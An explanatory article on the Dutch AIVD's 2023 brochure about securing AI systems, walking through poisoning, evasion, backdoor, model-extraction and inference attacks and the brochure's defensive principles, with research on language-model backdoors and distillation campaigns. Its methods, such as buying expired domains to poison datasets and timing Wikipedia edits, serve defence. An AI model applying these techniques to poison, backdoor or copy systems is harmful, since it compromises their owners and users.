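# The AIVD's 2023 brochure on developing AI systems securely

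## What is the brochure, who is it for and where did its content come from?

*AI-systemen: ontwikkel ze veilig* ("AI systems: develop them securely") is a brochure of about ten pages on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). The Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) published it in Dutch and English on 15 February 2023. It describes five kinds of attack on AI systems and gives five principles for defending against them.

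In its English announcement, the AIVD calls the attacks poisoning, input (evasion), backdoor, model reverse engineering and inversion, and inference. Some corrupt a system during development, while others fool a finished system or extract information that its owner wants to keep secret. Under the principles, developers should maintain the quality of their data, validate it, oversee their suppliers, make the model robust against attack and make it auditable, so that people can check how it reaches its results.

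The brochure came out less than three months after ChatGPT. In its annual report for 2023, the AIVD (2024) mentions it alongside its work on cloud computing and post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The AIVD describes AI and these two technologies as potentially important for the Netherlands and wants organisations to use them safely. The AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) later issued a follow-up on generative AI.

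### The AIVD and the NBV

The AIVD is part of the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. Besides investigating terrorists, extremists and spies, it helps other organisations protect themselves. The brochure comes from a unit that does this protective work, the Nationaal Bureau voor Verbindingsbeveiliging (NBV), which the AIVD's English pages call the National Communications Security Agency (NCSA).

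The Crypto Museum's *Nationaal Bureau voor de Verbindingsbeveiliging* (2023) dates the NBV to the summer of 1960, when it was an independent body under the Foreign Ministry, responsible for securing the communications of the government and the armed forces. The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 13 december 2000* (2000), a royal decree, moved that task to the Interior Ministry, and the bureau joined the intelligence service in 2001. In an information sheet on quantum computers, the AIVD (2014) described the bureau's work as advising government bodies on classified information, guiding the companies that develop encryption products, and evaluating security products. It also protects allies' secrets. A week after the brochure appeared, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Organisatiebesluit Algemene Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst 2023* (2023) confirmed the NBV as the Dutch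 security authority for NATO, the European Union and the European Space Agency.

In the brochure, the AIVD says the NBV aims to keep the Netherlands digitally safe from states and other "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, patient hacking groups that pursue chosen targets. The NBV describes itself as unique because it combines specialist security knowledge with the intelligence position of a secret service. It advises central government, vital sectors and businesses on protecting sensitive information, including state secrets. Vital sectors are those whose failure would endanger the country, such as energy and telecommunications.

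The AIVD reported that by 2023 it was receiving a growing number of enquiries, increasingly from organisations outside central government and the critical sectors it would normally advise, and that this strained its capacity. A public brochure can reach such organisations without the AIVD sending an adviser to each one, though the AIVD does not give this as its reason for writing the brochure.

The AIVD's Unit Weerbaarheid (Resilience Unit) has since succeeded the NBV, according to the AIVD's *Afkortingenlijst Unit Weerbaarheid*, a list of abbreviations. The brochure already places the NBV inside that unit, and the telephone number has stayed the same. *Verdedigbaar Netwerk* (2024), the current edition of a general AIVD guide to network security that the AI brochure recommends, repeats most of the NBV's self-description with little change, but its list of clients has knowledge institutions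 and the "top sectors" of the economy in place of business at large.

### What machine learning adds to the problem

The brochure is mostly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is a *model*. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect a large number of e-mails labelled "spam" or "not spam". These are the *training data*. In the *training phase*, the computer works through the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. In the *phase of use*, the developers apply the model to new e-mails. Some systems keep learning from new data during this phase, but many do not.

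The model learns which features of an e-mail count as suspicious from the examples, without a programmer specifying them. The patterns can be so complex that people can hardly recognise them. Reading the program code will therefore not show what the model has learned, or whether it has learned something wrong.

A system's *attack surface* is all the points where someone could attack it, such as weak passwords, faulty software and open network connections. AI systems share these weaknesses with ordinary computer systems, but the AIVD argues that they also have a different attack surface, so general cybersecurity measures alone are not enough. An attacker can try to fool the model, sabotage it or find out how it works, and the owner may not notice.

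The brochure opens with examples. In one, an automatic scanner for goods in transit lets weapons through. In another, a malware detector stops working because it received the wrong training data. The malware detector shows most clearly how an attack can differ from an ordinary break-in. If somebody adds harmful files labelled "harmless" to the training data, the finished detector will let similar files through even though the training software worked as designed, so there is no bug to repair. Ordinary security still matters because the attacker first needs permission to change the data, and the NBV offers its principles as an addition to good software and network practice. The brochure presents the examples as illustrations and doesn't tie any of them to a real incident.

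A result from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, illustrates the damage an attack can do. In *Counter AI*, a set of slides from 2022 for a TNO market day, Kamphuis reported on a model that had to decide whether something was related to malware. It correctly classified more than 95 percent of the malware before an attack and less than 25 percent afterwards. The slides don't describe the set-up, so we can't tell from them how easily an outsider could cause such a drop.

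How easily an attack succeeds depends partly on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain*, a white paper by Brink, Kamphuis and six colleagues at TNO (2023), distinguishes four levels of knowledge. In a "black box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model. "Gray box" means limited knowledge of the model or its training data, and "white box" means full knowledge of both. In a "transparent box" attack, the attacker also knows which defences the owner has put in place. Brink and colleagues also include a diagram showing where in a model's life each kind of attack strikes. Poisoning and backdoors are introduced during development, while the other attacks exploit access to the model after release. They conclude that a model is vulnerable at every stage.

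### A conversation instead of a checklist

The AIVD says the brochure is meant to get an organisation's AI experts and cybersecurity experts talking to each other about developing AI systems securely. The reason for this aim is that each group may lack knowledge the other has. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cites studies in which many machine learning practitioners did not know the specific weaknesses of their algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them. It adds that data science courses do not always cover security. A security officer may know networks well but not know how a training set is put together.

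The NBV says it deliberately gives no checklist or step-by-step plan, because readers might think their work was finished once they had completed it. Attacks on AI keep changing, so developers have to monitor a system while it is in use as well as consider security when they design it. The NBV compares its principles to those for secure coding, which programmers keep in mind while they write ordinary software.

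Its other reason is that the right measures differ from one organisation to the next. The NBV wants organisations to base their choices on risk management. An organisation should first ask what would happen if its model worked badly or was stolen, then decide how much risk it will accept, and only then decide where it needs strict measures. A model that sorts holiday photographs and one that searches containers for weapons may run on similar software, but hardly anyone would spend the same amount on protecting them.

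*Verdedigbaar Netwerk* explains this approach more fully. In it, the AIVD advises organisations to identify their "crown jewels", meaning the data and systems that are vital or secret, and to work out who might want them and which route an attacker would most likely take. Organisations can then use heavy protection where it matters and a lower level elsewhere, which saves scarce money and staff and limits how much security slows down work.

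The brochure's advice is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step, turning the NBV's questions into security measures, to the reader. An organisation with its own security staff can do this, but a small company that has just bought its first model may not know what a good answer looks like, and the brochure contains no test for whether it has done enough. For such cases, the brochure includes a telephone number and an e-mail address reserved for questions about AI.

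### TNO's attacks and the NCSC's framing

The AIVD credits its five principles to the NBV's own knowledge and experience and to information from partners, of whom it names TNO and the British NCSC. (The Netherlands has an NCSC too, which is a different organisation.) The credit stands beside the principles. The list of attacks carries none, although the resemblance to TNO's work is strongest there:

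| AIVD brochure, February 2023 | Kamphuis, slides, 2022 | Brink and colleagues, white paper, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| Input (evasion) | Input attack & evasion | Input/evasion |
| Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| Model reverse engineering & inversion | Reverse engineering | Model stealing |
| Inference | Inference | Membership inference |

The brochure's list matches the one in the slides, except that the order differs and "inversion" is added. The white paper divides the attacks into the same five types but uses narrower names for two of them. "Model stealing" covers only copying a model, and "membership inference" is the usual name for finding out whether a particular item was in the training data.

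The match in the five headings is significant because, according to Brink and colleagues, researchers had not agreed on a classification and often proposed overlapping ones. By their count, publications on such attacks in the cyber domain also rose from 24 in 2014 to more than 2,400 in 2021. Since TNO is one of the NBV's named partners, the two lists very likely have a common origin. It is less clear whether the NBV took its list from TNO or the two worked it out together.

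Brink and colleagues could not produce a comparable overview of defensive measures, because the publications were often inconclusive or used different terms. They did report one improvement from TNO's own research. Malware often contacts its controllers through internet domain names that an algorithm generates in bulk, and security software tries to recognise those names. TNO improved such a detector by adding malicious examples to its training data. However, a detector that has learned one type of malicious domain generally does worse on others, and nobody had yet developed a method for choosing the examples.

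The NBV seems to have based the framing of its advice on the British NCSC's principles of August 2022. The NCSC says its principles "provide context and structure" to help people "make educated decisions about system design and development processes" and assess the specific threats to a system. The Dutch sentence makes the same points in the same order, starting with "context en structuur". It is close to a translation, except that it omits the NCSC's list of intended readers and changes "a system" to "an AI system". The NCSC also declines to provide a checklist, tells readers to apply the principles in proportion to their risk, and wants them used alongside ordinary good practice. The warning about a false sense of being finished appears to be the NBV's own.

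The two documents are organised quite differently. The NCSC's staff arrived at their principles by "red teaming" a generic machine learning workflow, looking for weak points as an attacker would. They chose to arrange the principles by stage of a system's life, from the first plans to retirement, rather than by type of attack. For each principle they explain the reason, the goals and possible ways of carrying it out, and a table directs machine learning practitioners, senior decision makers and IT security staff to the parts they need. The NBV put the attacks first and kept the advice to a few pages. Of the NBV's five headings, only supply chain security has a direct counterpart among the NCSC's main themes.

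The British NCSC warns that many defences from academic research "may be imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain". The NBV's brochure recommends several of these techniques without a comparable warning, although it acknowledges that some attacks are hard to detect and does not promise complete safety.

### The summit in The Hague

The brochure appeared on the day that REAIM 2023, the first international summit on responsible AI in the military domain, opened in The Hague. The summit took place at the World Forum on 15 and 16 February, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023*. The Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence organised it with South Korea as co-host, some 2,000 delegates attended, and the participating governments agreed on a joint call to action (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

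TNO linked its white paper to the REAIM summit in the paper's closing note. In *First overview of cyberattack techniques by AI against AI*, its announcement of the paper, TNO also wrote that it was joining the summit's discussion. The AIVD doesn't mention the summit in the brochure or in its own announcement, so the shared date is no evidence that the NBV wrote the brochure for the summit.

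## Which five attacks does it describe, and how do they work?

### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes the data, the algorithm or the model so that the system no longer works as its owner intended. The AIVD gives the example of a spam filter that classifies malicious web links as safe. An attacker can add forged examples to the training data, alter existing ones or disrupt the labelling. All three methods work because a model learns what is correct only from its examples. The AIVD places these attacks in the training phase, but adds that an attacker can also tamper with the algorithm or the model before, during or after training.

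According to the AIVD, the attacker needs write access to at least part of "your data". That is true of a company that trains its filter on files from its own servers. It is misleading for models that learn from the web, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, released the same month as the brochure. They examined ten large image collections whose publishers distribute only a list of web addresses with labels or captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. In the meantime some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses.

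Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 percent of the collection LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying $60 worth of domains. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of the ten collections without access to a developer's computer. Earlier experiments had succeeded with 0.01 percent of the data, but those attackers could also rewrite the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copies its articles for download on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make an edit just before an article is copied, and the copy will include it. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

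Poisoning a language model takes a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

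Before this, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues found that success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. The same held when they used further training, known as fine-tuning, to teach a finished model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and their from-scratch experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Still, one person could publish 250 web pages on his own website.

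### Input (evasion) attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to an AI system without altering the system itself. The attack happens while the system is in use, and the attacker only needs to be able to give the model an input. In the AIVD's example, someone sticks a post-it note on a road sign, causing a self-driving car to misinterpret the sign completely and do something unwanted. The AIVD's English announcement instead uses the example of an image covered with noise. The AIVD considers these attacks very hard to detect because the changes are often minimal and sometimes invisible to people.

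A small calculation shows why tiny changes can be enough. Take a simple model that looks at 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 points in an image on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and classifies an image as a stop sign if the score is below zero and as a speed limit sign if it is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign scores −0.4. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 changes add 1.0. The score is now +0.6, and the model classifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

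Each change has little effect by itself, but the attack works because all the changes push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03. This is why a model can cope well with dirty lenses and bad weather and still fail against an attacker. The effect also grows with the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a shift of 0.001 per input would be enough, and nobody would see it. Even a small colour photograph has more than 100,000 values. Modern neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often behave in much the same way over such small steps.

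The post-it instead changes a few inputs by a large amount. In the example, moving 100 well-chosen points by 1.0 each would also shift the score by 1.0. Human drivers can see the note but ignore it.

To push in the right direction, the attacker has to know which weights are positive. An attacker who has a copy of the model can read them directly, while one who doesn't can work out the direction by making small changes to the input and seeing how the output changes, which takes more attempts.

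Buyers cannot always test for the weakness either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such altered inputs as widespread in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). It shows that a dishonest trainer could use a backdoor to deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a slightly altered version that fools it.

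### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker builds a weakness into the model during development and uses it later, whereas an evasion attack uses a weakness the model already has. The AIVD compares a backdoor to an extra branch in a decision tree, which lets an outsider determine the model's decision for particular inputs. In its example, a criminal organisation wants to stop a number-plate reader from recognising its cars. The attacker gets into the system where the developers are building the model and makes the model miss plates with a certain feature. The criminals then add that feature to their plates so that the reader never recognises them. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the reader works properly on plates without the feature.

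Attackers can also plant a backdoor without breaking in. Souly and colleagues did so in experiments using only poisoned text, so the brochure's first and third classes can describe the same attack. The AIVD also warns about ready-made models from the internet, because whoever downloads one rarely knows how its makers trained it. It adds that further training on the new owner's data does not always remove a backdoor, and the evidence supports this. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

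The brochure's boldest claim is that a well-made backdoor is very hard, if not impossible, to find. Goldwasser and colleagues had given a mathematical basis for this ten months earlier. They assume that the person who trains the model is the attacker, as might happen when a bank has an outside firm build its loan classifier. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as much of cryptography does. They then prove two results:

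- A trainer can put a backdoor into any model by means of a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model checks whether the fine details of an input, such as the last digits of the requested loan, contain a valid signature. Without the key, nobody who can only send queries will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.
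- For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that it starts from.

The second result is stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for models built on random features and for small networks with one hidden layer. It does not show that every large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its files.

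An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. If the training procedure can learn the rule from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models supported this, since the defender could learn the rule in every set-up where the backdoor worked. However, the defender needs the model's files and a supply of inputs that set off the backdoor, and someone who only suspects that a downloaded model is unsafe has no such inputs. Kaneko states that the proof concerns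 reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

Practical methods for detecting backdoors have improved since the brochure. Microsoft built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies partly on the fact that language models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether they change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a backdoor. It may not need to find the whole trigger, because part of one often works too. Microsoft reports good results and few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response.

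The scanner may do worse when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's sampling idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter and similar fiction. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 language models that they had given backdoors. The defender had the model's files and knew which harmful behaviour to look for, but had no training data. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Three methods that search automatically for a trigger never found it, and instead found general-purpose phrases that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers one by one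 worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a real defender could not count on.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used no such list. He examined the weights without running the model and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models. In eight further models, trained with a penalty that worked against this method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

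So the AIVD's claim still holds for a skilled attacker who controls the training. But "impossible" is now too pessimistic for a crude backdoor in a model whose files are available. A scan is worth trying in that case, though a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Model reverse engineering and inversion

The fourth class covers two attacks. In reverse engineering, the attacker tries to find out how a model works, either to steal it or to look for weaknesses. In inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the model's training data. Both attacks normally happen while the model is in use, and being able to query it can be enough to carry them out.

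The AIVD explains that an attacker can gradually work out how a model functions by sending it many queries. If the model with 1,000 inputs from the evasion example returns exact scores, an attacker can set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, then read off that input's weight. Repeating this for every input gives him the whole model after 1,000 queries. He can then run the copy on his own computer and test evasion attacks for as long as he likes, unseen by the owner. Large models have far too many parameters for this method, so attackers collect questions and answers from them and train their own model on these. This technique, known as *distillation*, reproduces a model's abilities without recovering its original parameters. Companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

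Inversion works backwards from a model's answers to the data it was trained on. With a face recogniser, an attacker can start from a meaningless image and keep adjusting it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a certain person. The image may gradually come to resemble that person. Language models can leak training data more directly, by repeating memorised passages, and Microsoft's scanner uses this weakness for defence.

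Large-scale copying can now be detected, although the AIVD calls the attacks in this class almost undetectable. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Individual questions looked innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on the same request, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic revealed the copying. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

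OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. OpenAI traced the first activity to early July. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data copiers obtained by around 90 to 99 percent.

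These are the companies' own accounts, and they have a commercial interest in the subject. Noticing a campaign is also easier than proving who is behind it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot AI. Detection may also come late. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, in a joint advisory of September 2026, date the copying back to at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They say the copiers spread their requests over many providers so that none would see the whole pattern. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

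The brochure's readers are also in a different position from these companies. Copying a leading language model takes millions of queries, and its owner has specialists who study the traffic. Copying a small classifier might take only a few thousand, which could easily go unnoticed in a day's normal use. Anyone who has the model's files can study them without sending its owner any queries. The AIVD's warning is probably still about right for many smaller organisations.

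### Inference attacks

An inference attack takes place while a model is in use, and uses the model's output to find out what was in its training data. In the AIVD's first example, somebody wants to know whether a face-recognition model was trained on a photograph of a particular person. In the second, an attacker has someone's name, address and telephone number and tries to obtain missing details, such as a bank account number or the citizen service number (BSN) that the Dutch government assigns to each resident. This can work if the training data included that person's details.

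The usual test relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. Suppose the face-recognition model gives the right name with 99 percent confidence for one photograph and about 90 percent for similar ones. That suggests the first photograph was in the training data, but the picture may just be unusually clear. A stronger test therefore uses *reference models*. The attacker trains several similar models, some with the photograph and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more. This requires the photograph, detailed output from the target, a good idea of how its developers trained it, and a lot of computing power.

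On large language models, the versions of this test that need little compute often did no better than guessing, and for a long time nobody had tried the more compute-intensive version at scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to test that version. They measured how often the attack gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. With 128 reference models for each attack, the results under normal training conditions were between about 0.55 and 0.70. The attack works, but it gives little certainty for most texts, and bigger models were not consistently more at risk.

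How often a model is trained on each example makes a clear difference. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Developers commonly train large language models on their data only once but often train image classifiers on the same pictures many times, so the AIVD's face-recognition example may well be more realistic than the language-model results suggest.

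Its second example, recovering a citizen service number, fits less well because it means reconstructing training data, which is also how the AIVD defines inversion. The fourth and fifth classes therefore overlap. The AIVD's English announcement largely avoids this overlap by limiting inference to determining whether a model's training data included specific information. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the American standards institute, instead groups data reconstruction, membership inference and model extraction together as attacks on privacy, and treats backdoors as a form of poisoning.

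Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could tell that a text was in the training data and how easily the attacker could extract it. So a developer who tests a model and finds that outsiders cannot tell whether a photograph was in the training data still doesn't know whether the model will reveal somebody's citizen service number.

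## Which five principles does it recommend, and how far do they protect?

The AIVD answers the five attacks with five principles, which it says do not correspond to them one-to-one. For some measures it names the attack it has in mind. For others, the link can only be inferred from how the attacks work:

| Measure | Attacks the AIVD names | Other attacks it should hinder (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
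| Data quality | Poisoning, input | Backdoors planted through data |
| Data validation | None | Poisoning, backdoors planted through data |
| Supply chain security | Backdoor | Poisoning |
| Robustness: adversarial training | Input | None |
| Robustness: rate limiting | None | Reverse engineering, inversion, some inference and input attacks |
| Robustness: red teaming | All five | None |
| Auditability | None | Backdoor, poisoning |

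The AIVD explicitly links only one measure, red teaming, to attacks that extract a model or its training data. Red teaming finds weaknesses but does not repair them.

### Data quality

Developers should know where their data comes from, how well structured it is and whether anyone has tampered with it. They should also be able to find items that make the model perform worse. All this is useful even if nobody attacks the system. The AIVD then names data transformations, gradient shaping and NULL-labelling as techniques that make training data or inputs harder to manipulate, but doesn't explain them.

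A *data transformation* simplifies an input before the model processes it. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 TNO review of defences by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, describes a transformation called feature squeezing. It reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths out differences between pixels, so an attacker has to make larger and more visible changes. Developers can also compare the model's answers before and after squeezing and treat a big difference as a warning.

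Suppose the software rounds every point in a grey image to black (0) or white (1). Rounding removes a change of 0.1 if the point was nearly black or nearly white, but the same change can turn a point at 0.45 white. The method therefore suits printed text better than photographs with many greys. Brink and colleagues warn that transformations can remove information the model needs and make its decisions harder to explain, which works against the AIVD's fifth principle.

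*Gradient shaping* limits how much any one example can influence the model. During training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. They tested a defence that shortens every gradient g above a chosen length C and can then blur it with random noise:

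used gradient = g × min(1, C / length of g) + noise

If C is 4, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 3 keeps its length.

How well this worked depended on the attack. When Hong and colleagues added many examples with random wrong labels, shortening the gradients cut the loss of accuracy from 2.8 to 1.1 percent. It did not help against a stronger attack, and some settings increased the damage. They also tested an attacker who wanted a model trained on shopping data to misclassify one particular customer. The defence cut the attacker's success rate with a single poisoned example from 47 to 9 percent. An attacker who could add several examples still succeeded more than 94 percent of the time, but needed about five on average instead of one. Adding enough noise to stop this attacker reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

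Needing five poisoned examples instead of one will hardly deter someone who can publish hundreds of web pages. The AIVD also lists gradient shaping as a way to process data, although it is a training method. An organisation that buys a finished model can't apply it to training that has already taken place.

*NULL-labelling* gives the model an extra answer, "invalid", for suspect inputs. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) first measured how large a change it took to fool their model. They then trained it on clean and altered images to give "invalid" a higher probability when the change was larger. The attackers in their tests could not see the model's parameters, so they had to build their own model and try the images that fooled it on the original. None of the handwritten digits and fewer than 10 percent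 of the traffic signs fooled the original too. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell only from 97.8 to 97.4 percent.

This defence suits systems where a person can deal with rejected inputs. If a goods scanner returns "invalid", a customs officer can open the crate. But Hosseini and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who have the model's parameters. Such an attacker can look for a change to the input that avoids both the correct answer and "invalid".

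### Data validation

The second principle concerns data from outside the organisation. Developers should find out how the dataset was created and avoid depending too much on one source. They should also keep checking the data, because a supplier may later add different labels that make the model less accurate.

The AIVD does not explain how to do this, but the NCSC suggests some methods. Several people can label the same item and flag disagreements, and buyers can audit a random selection of labels. Publishers can also provide a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Brink and colleagues add that developers can collect data from varied sources at unpredictable times, which makes it harder for an attacker to time a malicious Wikipedia edit.

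A hash would expose the swapped images that Carlini and colleagues warned about, as long as the publisher made it before the swap. It does not help if the data contained poison from the start. Random checks are good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. If 0.01 percent of a dataset is poisoned and somebody inspects 1,000 random items, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned item is:

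1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is less than 10 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take about 30,000 items. The inspector must also recognise the poison, but one attack that Hong and colleagues tested uses images that look normal to people and carry the correct label.

### Supply chain security

According to the AIVD, building or examining a model yourself makes it much harder for anyone to introduce a backdoor, but it takes a lot of knowledge, skill and time. Some organisations also lack the data or computing power. The AIVD advises them to look at the supplier's guarantees, spot-check external data and models for errors, and use trusted suppliers where possible.

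Even a model built in-house can acquire a backdoor through poisoned data, and a trusted supplier may have unknowingly trained its model on such data. Spot checks on a finished model and ordinary tests are both unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the tester doesn't know its trigger.

The advice is least helpful to an organisation that can only buy a *closed* model, which it can query without seeing the model's files. The organisation can't inspect the training data, scan the weights for a backdoor or retrain the model freely. The NCSC warns that the supply chain risk is higher when a model's makers do not reveal how they created it.

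Most of the measures available to such a buyer are outside the model. In the contract, it can ask for test results, information about the training data and notice of changes. It can also run its own test cases after each update. The NCSC suggests combining the model with fixed if-then rules and human supervision to limit the harm from a wrong answer. For example, a bank could let the model assess loan applications but require an employee to approve every loan above a certain amount, which would limit the damage from an undetected backdoor.

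### Robustness

The AIVD defines robustness as how well a model handles unusual input, changes in the data and attempts at misuse. The first three principles contribute to robustness, and the fourth adds adversarial training, detection of manipulated inputs, rate limiting and red teaming.

In adversarial training, developers train the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a formula:

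min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training example, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of permitted changes, such as making each pixel up to 3 percent lighter or darker. The part in brackets finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss, and E is the average over all examples. Training then adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

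In the evasion example, changing all 1,000 inputs by 0.1 shifted the model's score by 1.0. Suppose adversarial training keeps the weights of the 200 most reliable inputs and sets the rest to zero. The same attack can now shift the score by only 0.2, so the model still classifies a stop sign that scores −0.4 as a stop sign. However, the model no longer uses the other 800 inputs, some of which may have helped it classify ordinary images.

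Adversarial training can considerably reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model classifies 75.28 percent correctly under attack, up from the 46 percent that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. On unaltered photographs, it gets 93.6 percent right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Among models of the same or similar design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on this test by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

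Whether the robust model is the better choice depends on how often attacks occur. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7 percent of all images are attacked, and few systems face that many attacks. But some mistakes are more serious than others, and the owner of a weapons scanner may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one gun.

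Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the changes in S. A model trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a few large ones, such as the post-it on the road sign.

Brink and colleagues have a similar reservation about adversarial training in their 2024 review. They collected papers from Scopus, an academic literature database, assessed them with ASReview, a machine learning tool for literature reviews, and grouped the defences by stage of a model's life. Most of the defences were meant to stop evasion. Adversarial training can greatly improve a model's resistance and is fairly easy to add when developers retrain the model. However, nobody can know all future attacks, and choosing a representative set of examples remains difficult.

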